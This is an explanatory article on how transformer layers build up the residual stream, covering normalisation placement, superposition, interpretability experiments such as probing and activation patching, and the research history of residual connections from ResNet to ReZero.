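# What the Layers of a Deep Network Compute: Residual Streams and Hidden States

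## How the hidden state is built up

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence through a stack of layers. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. These models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute at each position a probability for every possible next token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. The layers all have the same structure, but each has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

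For every token, the network holds one vector, or list of numbers, called the hidden state. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in, whereas layers in many earlier networks replaced the old vector with a new one. The path that carries the old vector past the layer is called a residual connection, an idea that transformers inherited from image recognition. A token's successive hidden states therefore form a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

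Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so subtracting the vector that entered a layer from the vector that left it gives what the layer added. Researchers can then study how that difference contributed to the prediction. Much of what they know about how language models work internally starts with this subtraction.

### One token's path

To process the last token of the text "The capital of France is", the model first looks up a vector for "is" in a table called the embedding matrix. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines the starting vector as the sum of this word embedding and a position embedding, which encodes where the token is in the text. Many current models omit the position embedding and add position information through attention instead. Either way, the starting vector $h_0$ for "is" contains nothing about France.

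The attention sublayer of the first layer can change that, since attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by one matrix to get a query $q_i$. It multiplies the vectors at all positions $j$ up to and including $i$ by two further matrices to get keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$. Then it computes

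$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{key}}}}\right), \qquad c_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d_{\mathrm{key}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, so $c_i$ is a weighted average of the values. A last matrix maps this average back to the full width of the hidden state. A head that puts most of its weight on "France" copies information from that position to the position of "is".

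The MLP sublayer comes next and transforms each token's vector separately. In its classic form, it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector $x$ to a longer list of numbers, the neurons. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear; a common choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. $W_2$ maps the result back to the original width.

In the design called pre-norm, each sublayer works on a normalised copy of the hidden state, a copy rescaled to a standard size, while the running sum itself stays as it is. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $l$ of such a model as

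$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat h_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l$$

Here $a_l$ is the attention update and $m_l$ is the MLP update. The MLP's input already includes the attention update from the same layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that Pythia models instead compute both updates in parallel. These models still add both updates to the hidden state in the same way.

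After the last of $L$ layers, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and " Paris" should get a high one.

Substituting each equation into the next gives the sum on which much of the later analysis rests:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

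In a model with 96 layers, the final hidden state is the sum of 193 terms: the embedding, 96 attention updates and 96 MLP updates. Each attention update is itself a sum of one term per head. The final normalisation divides the total by a single number. Once that number is known for a given text, every logit can be split into contributions from the individual terms, so one can compute how much any sublayer directly raised or lowered the score of " Paris".

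The embedding term contributes as well. In a model with no layers, the embedding would go straight to the unembedding, and the model could at best learn which token tends to follow which. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that every transformer still has this direct path, and that it often helps with pairs that general grammatical rules do not cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

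### Reading and writing

The running sum does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic, described it as a communication channel between layers. In their terms, a sublayer reads from the residual stream by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, and writes to it by multiplying its own result by another matrix and adding the product. Both operations are linear projections. They matter most for attention heads, which often work with only 64 or 128 of the thousands of dimensions the hidden state may have, so each head reads only a narrow slice of the vector. Two heads that write into separate slices need not interfere with each other. What a head writes stays in the sum unless a later sublayer adds its negative.

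Two sublayers can therefore be connected across any number of layers in between. Multiplying the earlier sublayer's output matrix by the later one's input matrix shows how strongly the later one responds to what the earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

Dunefsky and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement for MLPs. They trained a transcoder, a wider stand-in for an MLP in which only a few units are active at a time. Each unit has a read vector, which determines how active it becomes, and a write vector, which the stand-in adds to its output in proportion to that activity. The direct contribution of unit $i$ in one layer to unit $i'$ in a later layer is then

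$$z_i \,\bigl(w_i \cdot r_{i'}\bigr)$$

with $z_i$ the activity of the first unit, $w_i$ its write vector and $r_{i'}$ the read vector of the second. The activity changes with the text, while the product in brackets depends on the trained weights alone. The same product with token embeddings in place of write vectors shows which tokens a unit responds to. For one unit in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all of them endings of European and mostly Polish surnames. Later work extended the method to stand-ins whose units write to several layers at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, caution that these too only approximate the MLPs they replace, so that a circuit traced through them may cover only part of the original computation.

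In this example the property "Polish surname" corresponds to a direction in the hidden state. Such a feature direction $\phi$ is a vector along which the strength of some property varies, so that the product $\phi \cdot h$ gives a rough reading of how strongly the property is present. Nothing ties these directions to individual entries of the vector. One could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and obtain a model with the same behaviour. (Inside an MLP this does not hold, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately.)

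A single vector has to carry information along many such directions at once. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to one, as do the neurons in later layers. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features interfere with one another. If two features' directions have a cosine of 0.1 with each other, one feature present at strength 10 adds 1 to the reading of the other, whether or not the other is present.

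How far this picture is true remains unsettled. Barez and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence for it. Simple linear classifiers find many properties in hidden states, and sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a hidden state into a few active directions, have recovered millions of usable features. They also list counterexamples to the strong claim that every concept is a direction, namely representations that depend on nonlinear transformations or spread over several interacting subspaces. Even when a direction works, the model may also encode the concept in other ways. It is safest to treat the picture as a good approximation for the cases in which a feature direction has been found and tested.

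### Where the normalisation sits

Two forms of normalisation are common. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, give the older one, LayerNorm, as

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v) = \gamma\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $v$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. RMSNorm, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists for the Llama and Mistral models, leaves out the subtraction of the mean. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies by the learned gain:

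$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v) = \gamma\,\frac{v}{\mathrm{RMS}(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(v) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k v_k^2}$$

Whether the sum above holds depends on where the network applies normalisation. *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019) describes both pre-norm and post-norm designs with one formula, $x_{l+1} = f(x_l + F(x_l))$, where $F$ is the sublayer. In pre-norm, $f$ returns its input unchanged, and the normalisation is inside $F$. In post-norm, which the original 2017 transformer used, $f$ is the normalisation, so the network rescales the whole sum after every addition.

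Post-norm rescales early updates at every later step. *Transformers without Tears* (2019) illustrates the effect with a constant multiplier $\lambda$. If each step scales the running sum by $\lambda$, a vector written early is multiplied by $\lambda$ once for every step it passes. With $\lambda = 0.9$, about 0.004 per cent of it is left after 96 steps. The factors in LayerNorm vary from text to text, and training can offset them through the gain, so real post-norm models need not lose their early updates. But their last hidden state is not the plain sum of what the sublayers wrote. Pre-norm preserves that sum, but nothing keeps it at a standard size, so the model needs one extra normalisation before the unembedding.

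Engineers originally preferred pre-norm because it made transformers easier to train. Xiong and colleagues showed that in a freshly initialised post-norm transformer, the gradients (the signals used to adjust weights) are large near the output. Post-norm training therefore had to begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs slowly from almost zero. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, without warm-up and about 34 with it. With a 500-step warm-up and the higher of two learning rates, it scored only 2.77. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up.

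Later work has reopened the question of where to place normalization. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes a trade-off: in pre-norm models the sum grows with depth and later updates count for less, while post-norm limits the scale but makes gradients unstable. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) argues for a stabilised post-norm in very deep models. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) trained small models to imitate a larger one and found almost no difference when all layers trained together, with validation losses of 2.7603 for pre-norm and 2.7607 for post-norm. When it added layers during training, post-norm had the lower loss, at 2.7330 against 2.7658 for pre-norm. These results come from one distillation set-up and do not settle what happens at full scale.

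Current models also differ in where they normalise. The 16 pre-trained language models that *LayerRoPE* (2026) examined include pre-norm, post-norm and peri-norm designs. Peri-norm normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer. It does not normalise the running sum itself, so the equation still holds, with normalised updates. For any other model, it is worth checking the architecture before treating the hidden state as a sum.

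### An example with four numbers

Suppose for simplicity that a hidden state has only four entries, $h = (3, 0, 4, 0)$, and that each entry is the strength of one feature. The length of the vector is 5. Its root mean square is 2.5, so with a gain of 1 the next sublayer receives $(1.2, 0, 1.6, 0)$.

Csordás and colleagues classify an update $u$ by its cosine with the hidden state to which the sublayer adds it:

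$$\cos(u, h) = \frac{u \cdot h}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert}$$

They interpret a value of zero as the sublayer writing something new, a negative value as it erasing what is already there, and a positive value as it strengthening what is already there. The table shows the test applied to four possible updates.

| Update | Cosine with $h$ | New hidden state | What the next sublayer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
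| (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | (3, 2, 4, 0) | (1.11, 0.74, 1.49, 0) |
| (1.5, 0, 2, 0) | 1 | (4.5, 0, 6, 0) | (1.2, 0, 1.6, 0) |
| (−3, 0, 0, 0) | −0.6 | (0, 0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| (−3, 0, 2.25, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 6.25, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |

The first update writes a value into an entry that was zero. The normalisation then divides by a larger number, so the two older features reach the next sublayer slightly weaker, at 1.11 and 1.49, even though their values in the sum have not changed.

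The second update makes the vector 50% longer without changing its direction. RMSNorm divides out the extra length, so the next sublayer receives the same input as it would have without the update. The update still has an effect later, because adding a given vector changes the direction of a longer state less. Adding $(0, 2, 0, 0)$ to the lengthened state gives the second feature a normalised strength of 0.52, compared with 0.74 if it were added to the original state.

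The third update removes the first feature and has a cosine of −0.6, so the test correctly classifies it as erasure. The fourth also removes that feature completely, but it strengthens the third feature enough to bring the cosine to 0. The test therefore classifies it as adding a new feature, although no new entry has appeared. After normalisation, both updates give the same result, so the next sublayer receives the same input in either case.

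The verdict also depends on the assumption that each feature lies along one of the four entries. If $(3, 0, 4, 0)$ instead expressed a single feature pointing in that direction, the fourth update would add something new, since it is at right angles to that feature. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the intuition may not fully carry over when features are in superposition, and that when an update mixes new content with strengthening or erasing, the cosine does not show the new part. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) still uses the test. It averages the cosine over sublayers and takes the depth at which it turns from negative to positive as one measure of how many layers a model uses effectively. The sign of an average over many tokens and thousands of dimensions can indicate a broad change of role, but it cannot establish what any single update did.

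### Addition and linearity

A late hidden state is the sum of all earlier updates, but the computer scientist John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that this does not make the residual stream linear, as some believe, and so linearity cannot be the reason that methods which add or read off vectors are valid. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state at layer $q$. The state at a later layer does not change by just $v$ or a simple function of $v$, because every update after layer $q$ is now computed from a different state. The nonlinear function in the MLPs and the division in the normalisation alter those updates in ways that the sum does not reveal, and attention also draws on other tokens.

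A neuron that subtracts 1 from the first normalised entry and applies ReLU responds nonlinearly to changes in the hidden state. When the hidden state is $h = (3, 0, 4, 0)$, the neuron outputs 0.2. Adding $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ to $h$ raises the output by 0.46, while subtracting the same vector lowers it by only 0.2, which turns the neuron off. In a linear system, the two changes would be equal and opposite.

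Hewitt adds that the hidden state can be written as a weighted sum of layer outputs even in a network without residual connections. If each layer replaces the vector, the latest output has a weight of one and the rest have a weight of zero. If being such a sum were enough to make a network linear, every network would be linear.

Despite this argument, we can still add up and compare the updates for one text after the model has run, because they are then fixed vectors. Barez and colleagues rely on the same restriction in their survey when they treat normalisation as a fixed rescaling for a given input. However, we cannot use the sum to predict the result of a change. Hewitt's objection is also weaker for what a single attention head reads than for what an MLP reads. An MLP's input matrix can read every direction of the hidden state, so knowing that the operation begins with a linear step tells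 us little. A head with 128 dimensions cannot read most directions in a much wider vector, although those directions still affect the number by which the normalisation divides.

Adding vectors to hidden states often changes a model's behaviour in the intended way. Hewitt accepts this and suggests that residual connections may help training find functions for which such additions work. He insists that each method be judged by its results, which is reasonable because the architecture alone can't show that a method works.

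### Three kinds of experiment

Probing is the least intrusive method. The researcher collects hidden states from many texts, labels each text with some property, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. High accuracy shows that such a classifier can recover the property from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it, since the information may be left over from an earlier step and have no effect on later ones. A powerful classifier may also compute the property itself from other clues. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues describe training the same classifier on random labels and reporting how much better it does on the real ones. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the property may be present in a form the classifier cannot detect.

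Ablation tests for use. The researcher removes a component's output and compares the model's predictions with and without it. In a residual network this is easy to do: leaving an update out of the sum amounts to setting $h_{l+1} = h_l$, and the remaining layers still receive a vector of the right shape. A common measure of the damage is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one of them gives less probability to tokens that the other rates as likely:

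$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If a behaviour collapses when a component's output is set to zero, the component was necessary for that behaviour on the texts tested. However, the missing update can leave later layers with a vector unlike any they received in training, so many researchers substitute the component's average output instead of zero. If the behaviour doesn't change, the component may still have contributed to it, because another component can carry the same information or compensate for the loss.

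Activation patching tests what a vector causes by replacing it with one from a different run. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and stores the hidden state above "Italy" at some layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of France is" and replaces the vector above "France" with the stored one. If the prediction changes from " Paris" to " Rome", the stored vector carried enough information to change the answer in this setting. Repeating the swap at every layer and position shows which positions hold that information at each layer.

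A patching result holds for the chosen pair of texts, layer and position, and other routes to the same answer may exist. Swapping a whole hidden state also doesn't show which of its directions mattered. To find out, researchers swap only the part of the vector that lies along a direction identified by probing. If the answer still changes, later layers respond to that direction, which can't be established from the probe's accuracy alone.

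## Why residual networks made no change the default

Residual connections came into wide use as a solution to a problem in image recognition. By 2015, researchers could train networks with tens of layers, but beyond a certain depth, adding more made the results worse. He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied this problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) and proposed the design that transformers later adopted. Their networks consist of convolutional layers, which compute each output value from a small patch of the input, usually 3 by 3 positions across all channels. In these networks, the hidden state is everything one layer passes to the next.

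### The degradation problem

Kaiming He and colleagues first trained plain networks, in which each layer replaces the output of the one before it. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. A network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, on the training images as well as the test images. Overfitting therefore doesn't explain the worse test result, because a network that overfits memorises its training images and does badly only on new ones.

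This result is odd because a good solution for the deeper network is easy to construct. If 20 of its layers are copied from the trained 20-layer network and each of the other 36 returns its input unchanged (an identity mapping), the 56-layer network computes the same function as the 20-layer one and has the same training error. So a solution at least that good existed, but training did not find it. Kaiming He and colleagues called this the degradation problem.

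Plain networks also got worse with depth on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong, was 27.94% with 18 layers and 28.54% with 34. The deeper network had higher training error throughout, and training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem.

Kaiming He and colleagues thought that vanishing gradients, the obvious explanation, were unlikely to be why their deep plain networks trained poorly. Training computes gradients from the output backwards and multiplies by another derivative at every layer, so the gradients can shrink to almost nothing before they reach the early layers. But these networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images, and the researchers checked that the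 gradients had a healthy size. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but did not establish why.

### Learning the difference

Suppose that a few consecutive layers should ideally compute some function $H(x)$. He and colleagues had the layers compute the difference from the input instead, and added the input back afterwards:

$$F(x) = H(x) - x, \qquad y = F(x) + x$$

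In their smaller networks, $F$ consists of two convolutional layers with a ReLU between them, and a second ReLU follows the addition. The two layers and the shortcut around them make up a residual block. Any function that can be written in one form can also be written in the other, so the change affects only how easily training finds the function.

Returning the input unchanged may be easier for a residual block to learn than for a plain layer. A 3-by-3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. For a plain layer to return its input, 64 particular weights must equal 1 and all the others 0. Training usually starts from random weights around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 for a layer of this size, so those 64 weights start far from 1. If all the weights were zero, a plain layer would output only zeros. A residual block returns its input as soon as the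 weights of its second convolution are all zero. The ReLU after the addition doesn't change the result, because the block's input has already passed through one.

On ImageNet, the residual networks had top-1 errors of 27.88% with 18 layers and 25.03% with 34. They had exactly as many weights as their plain counterparts, because a shortcut that copies its input has no weights. The shortcuts sped up training at 18 layers but barely changed the final error. At 34 layers they reduced the error by 3.5 percentage points, as one would expect if they fixed a problem caused by depth. Versions with up to 152 layers had even lower errors, and a combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification competition.

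Adding layers reduced test error only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, test error fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.43% at 110, but was 7.93% at 1,202. The 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty, to a training error below 0.1%. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed its higher test error to overfitting, since it had 19.4 million weights for only 50,000 training images.

### Why the shortcut has no scale factor

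He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what the shortcut does for the gradient. If nothing follows the addition, the state after block $L$ is the state at any earlier block $l$ plus all the updates in between. With $\mathcal{E}$ for the training loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{E}}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{E}}{\partial x_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F(x_i)\right)$$

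The 1 in the brackets comes from the shortcut, which carries the gradient from the late block to the early one without passing it through any weights, however many blocks lie between them. The total would vanish only if the other term equaled −1, which is unlikely to happen for every image in a batch. The early layers therefore receive a training signal even when the weights in the later blocks are tiny.

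If every block multiplies its shortcut by a constant $\lambda$, then $x_{l+1} = \lambda x_l + F(x_l)$, and the 1 in the gradient becomes $\lambda^{L-l}$. The factor compounds across blocks, as it did for early updates in the post-norm example. The 110-layer network has 54 blocks. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the factor over all of them is $0.9^{54}$, or about 0.003, so the direct path carries almost none of the signal forward or the gradient backward. With $\lambda = 1.1$, the factor is about 170, and the signal explodes.

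The table gives median test errors on CIFAR-10 from the 2016 experiments, which tested several modified shortcuts in this network and trained each version five times. In the gated versions, the network computes a number $g$ between 0 and 1 from the input, and the bias sets how large $g$ is at the start of training.

| Shortcut multiplied by | $F$ multiplied by | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.61% |
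| 0.5 | 1 | above 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.35% |
| $1-g$, bias starts at −6 | $g$ | 8.70% |
| $1-g$, bias starts at 0 | 1 | 12.86% |
| $1-g$, bias starts at −6 | 1 | 6.91% |
| learned 1-by-1 convolution | 1 | 12.22% |

A bias of −6 makes $1-g$ about 0.998 at the start, so the shortcut is almost unscaled. With that bias, the version that gated only the shortcut nearly matched the original. When the gate acted on both paths, every starting bias from 0 to −5 failed. The product of the shortcut factors cannot fully explain those failures, because at −5 roughly 70% of the signal would still get through all 54 blocks at the start, if the gate's other inputs average out to zero.

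Two of the modified shortcuts, the convolution and the gate on the shortcut alone, can represent an unscaled shortcut if training sets their weights to pass the input through. Networks that used them still ended with higher training error than those with unscaled shortcuts. He and colleagues concluded that the problem was optimisation, not what the networks could represent. Training had also missed an available good solution in the 56-layer plain network.

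The 2015 design did not quite meet the condition in the derivation, because the ReLU after each addition set negative values on the main path to zero. The follow-up moved batch normalisation and ReLU into the branch, ahead of the convolutions. In a 1,001-layer network, this lowered the CIFAR-10 test error from 7.61% to 4.92%. Pre-norm transformers follow the same principle by normalising only the copy passed to each sublayer.

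### Gates that keep or replace

Seven months before the residual network, a short report called *Highway Networks* (2015) had proposed a different way to let a layer pass its input through. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, gave the full account. A highway layer computes

$$y = T(x)\,H(x) + (1 - T(x))\,x$$

where $H$ is an ordinary layer and $T$ is a learned gate with a value between 0 and 1 for each entry. At 0 the layer copies the entry, and at 1 it replaces it. To write at full strength, a highway layer must therefore give up the old value, whereas a residual block keeps the old value and adds to it.

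The gate controls how much a layer changes its input, and its setting can differ from one input to the next. Srivastava and colleagues gave the gates a negative bias so that each layer would start close to "no change". A bias of −2, for example, sets $T$ to about 0.12. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a 100-layer highway network reached a training loss more than 100 times lower than a plain network of similar size.

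Srivastava and colleagues also examined the trained gates in two 50-layer networks. They expected training to raise the biases and so open the gates, but most biases fell further. In the network for CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes, the layers with the most negative biases had the most active gates on average. For any single image only a few gates were open, and different images opened different ones, so the low biases had made the gates more selective without shutting them.

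This is the closest any of these early networks came to changing the state only where a change was useful. To find out which layers mattered, the researchers closed all the gates of one layer at a time and measured performance on the training set. For MNIST, closing any layer from about the 15th to the 45th had almost no effect, and around 60% of the layers made no noticeable contribution. For CIFAR-100, closing any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably reduced performance. The number of idle layers thus depended on the difficulty of the task.

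### How close to zero the updates start

A residual block has no such gate, so it leaves the state unchanged only when it computes an update of zero. Calling no change the default could mean that a zero update is easy to represent, that training starts near it, or that training ends near it. The count of weights above supports the first claim. The other two depend on how the network is initialised and trained, and the shortcut alone guarantees neither.

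De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, calculated how residual blocks behave at the start of training. In their simplified network, without normalisation, a branch with standard random weights produces an update with the same variance as its input. Each block therefore doubles the variance of the state, and is far from an identity mapping because its update contributes as much variance as everything before it.

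With batch normalisation on the branch, every update has a variance of about 1, whatever the size of the state. The variance of the state then grows by 1 per block and is about $\ell$ when it enters block $\ell$. The new update makes up only

$$\frac{1}{\ell + 1}$$

of the variance that leaves the block. In the 54th block this is less than 2%. Most blocks of a deep network therefore start close to the identity, although the network as a whole does not. After 54 blocks the original input accounts for only one part in 55 of the variance.

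To test whether this was why normalised networks train well, De and Smith removed the normalisation and put a learned multiplier $\alpha$ at the end of each branch. They trained networks with 16, 100 and 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10. With $\alpha$ starting at 1, the two deeper networks did not train at all. With $\alpha$ starting at 0, the 1,000-layer network reached 94.3% accuracy, compared with 94.6% with batch normalisation. Starting $\alpha$ at one over the square root of the number of blocks worked about as well. Dividing each block's output by $\sqrt{2}$, which only keeps the state from growing, failed at 1,000 layers. This shows that stable signals were not enough and that the updates had to be small relative to the state. De and Smith argue that the same reasoning applies to pre-norm transformers, where normalisation also sits on the branch.

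In *ReZero is All You Need*, Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020) made the same change to transformers. They removed LayerNorm and wrote each sublayer as $x_{i+1} = x_i + \alpha_i F(x_i)$ with $\alpha_i = 0$ at the start, so the stack began as an exact identity mapping. While $\alpha_i$ is zero, it receives a gradient but the sublayer's weights do not. The weights start to learn once $\alpha_i$ has moved. With 64 layers, post-norm transformers diverged even with learning-rate warm-up, and so did the new design when $\alpha_i$ started at 1. When $\alpha_i$ started at 0, the new design trained at both 64 and 128 layers.

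### How close to zero they end

A block's output can start near zero and grow during training. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues published the first evidence of how large these outputs are in trained networks. They measured the standard deviation of the output of every 3-by-3 layer in networks trained on CIFAR-10, after batch normalisation and before the ReLU or the addition. The outputs were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller in the 110-layer residual network than in those with 56 or 20 layers.

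The measurement shows only indirectly how much each block changes the running sum. Batch normalisation sets each channel's standard deviation to 1 and then multiplies by a learned gain, so the small outputs largely reflect small gains. Half of the measured layers are the first in their block, and their output reaches the running sum only through the second layer. The measurement also leaves out the size of the state to which each update is added.

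ReZero's multipliers followed a similar pattern in transformers. Bachlechner and colleagues found that they rose quickly to a peak early in training and then declined. At the end their average size was 0.0898 in the 12-layer model and 0.0185 in the 64-layer model. When the multipliers in the 12-layer model started at 1 instead, training pushed them down over about the first 50 steps and they ended with a similar pattern, so the small values were not simply left over from a start at zero. However, a small multiplier does not necessarily mean a small update, because halving $\alpha_i$ and doubling the output of $F$ leaves the update unchanged.

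Multiplying these averages by the number of layers gives 1.08 for 12 layers and 1.18 for 64, so the total hardly changed and the deeper model divided it among more layers. Bachlechner and colleagues note that the model used all layers to a similar degree by the end of training, whereas many layers of the highway network on MNIST were idle. This suggests that a layer's update can be small either because the layer has little to add or because the work is spread over many layers.

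"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) argued that if the best function is closer to an identity mapping than to a function that outputs zero, training should find it more easily by learning a small correction than by learning the whole function from scratch. The paper also said that identity mappings are unlikely to be optimal in real cases. On this view, "no change" is a useful reference point from which every layer is expected to depart.

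### Gradients that lose their pattern

Kaiming He and colleagues found healthy gradients in plain networks that still trained badly, which the account so far does not explain. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) proposed an explanation based on the pattern of the gradients rather than their size.

"The Shattered Gradients Problem" took freshly initialised networks with one input number and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. In a network with a single hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. In a plain network with 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, with no relation between neighbours. This is bad for training because each step averages the gradients over a batch of examples, and unrelated gradients mostly cancel, even when each has a normal size.

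Balduzzi and colleagues then derived how fast the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls with the number of layers $L$:

$$\text{plain: } \frac{1}{2^L} \qquad \text{residual: } \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{L} \qquad \text{residual with batch normalisation: about } \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}$$

At 50 layers these come to about $10^{-15}$, 0.0000006 and 0.14. The shortcut alone helps a little, and combining it with normalisation helps much more, which agrees with De and Smith. Scaling the updates down further keeps the correlation even higher. For a 100-layer network with batch normalisation, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1 with unscaled updates and 0.7 with updates multiplied by 0.1.

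If this explanation is right, preventing the shattering in some other way should make shortcuts unnecessary. Balduzzi and colleagues paired every ReLU with a mirrored copy and chose the starting weights so that the nonlinear parts cancelled and the network began as a linear function, whose gradient is the same everywhere. Thin networks that started this way, with up to 198 layers and no shortcuts, did about as well on CIFAR-10 as residual networks. The experiments were preliminary, and the theory covers only the moment before training begins. De and Smith add that a linear start is not enough, since deep linear networks with ordinary random weights are also hard to train. The mirrored networks also had orthogonal starting weights, which roughly rotate the signal and so preserve its size.

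The result still weakens the idea that training must start from "no change", because it can also start from a rotation. It also gives a reason for small updates that doesn't depend on whether a layer has anything to add. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated that in a variant of the highway network, the correlation stays near 0.6 at any depth if each layer contributes a share of $1/L$ to the variance. The drawback, they note, is that each layer's contribution becomes increasingly trivial as the network gets deeper.

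### What a useless update costs

The usual training loss depends on the network's predictions, not on how much each layer writes, so it penalises an update only if the update makes the predictions worse. If a layer writes along a direction that no later layer reads, the predictions stay the same, and the loss produces no gradient to shrink that update.

Weight decay is the closest thing to a general penalty on changing the hidden state. It shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step, and only weights that help lower the loss get a gradient that pushes them back up. Kaiming He and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001. Under their CIFAR-10 settings, a weight that received no gradient from the loss would shrink to about 3% of its starting value over the 64,000 training steps.

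Driving the convolution weights towards zero, the route to an identity mapping that He and colleagues described, does not literally work in their networks, because batch normalisation follows each convolution. If all the weights of a convolution are halved, the normalisation divides by a standard deviation half as large, and its output stays the same. De and Smith point out that the function of a normalised network therefore does not depend on the scale of these weights. The update shrinks only if the normalisation's own gain and offset do.

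Deep residual networks can also train without weight decay. De and Smith's 1,000-layer network had no normalisation, but it could train because its residual branches started small. It reached 92.1% accuracy without weight decay and 94.3% with it.

In a pre-norm transformer, by contrast, the normalisation comes before the sublayer's weights, so halving an MLP's output matrix halves what that matrix adds to the residual stream. Weight decay on the matrix therefore shrinks updates that do not help reduce the loss. It also shrinks useful updates, and its penalty depends on the size of the weights rather than the size of the update on a given text.

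In these models, a useless update can also slightly weaken the older features after normalisation, as writing into an empty entry did in the earlier example with four numbers. If no later layer uses the new entry, this weakening brings no benefit, but the harm is mild because later layers can learn to read the older features more strongly.

### Tests on transformers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on transformers has not settled on one explanation. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) analyzes mathematically how fast training converges and credits the residual connection with keeping the computation numerically stable. The transformer it analyzes has only one layer and one attention head, so the benefit it describes cannot come from solving a problem caused by depth.

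*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists three older accounts of residual connections. The first is the identity-mapping view. The second treats the network as a collection of many paths of different lengths, with the short ones carrying most of the gradient. The third treats the layers as small time steps in solving a differential equation, which fits well with updates that shrink as layers are added. The paper itself emphasizes that a residual connection gives later layers both a block's input and its output. These accounts are compatible, and only the first gives the identity a special role.

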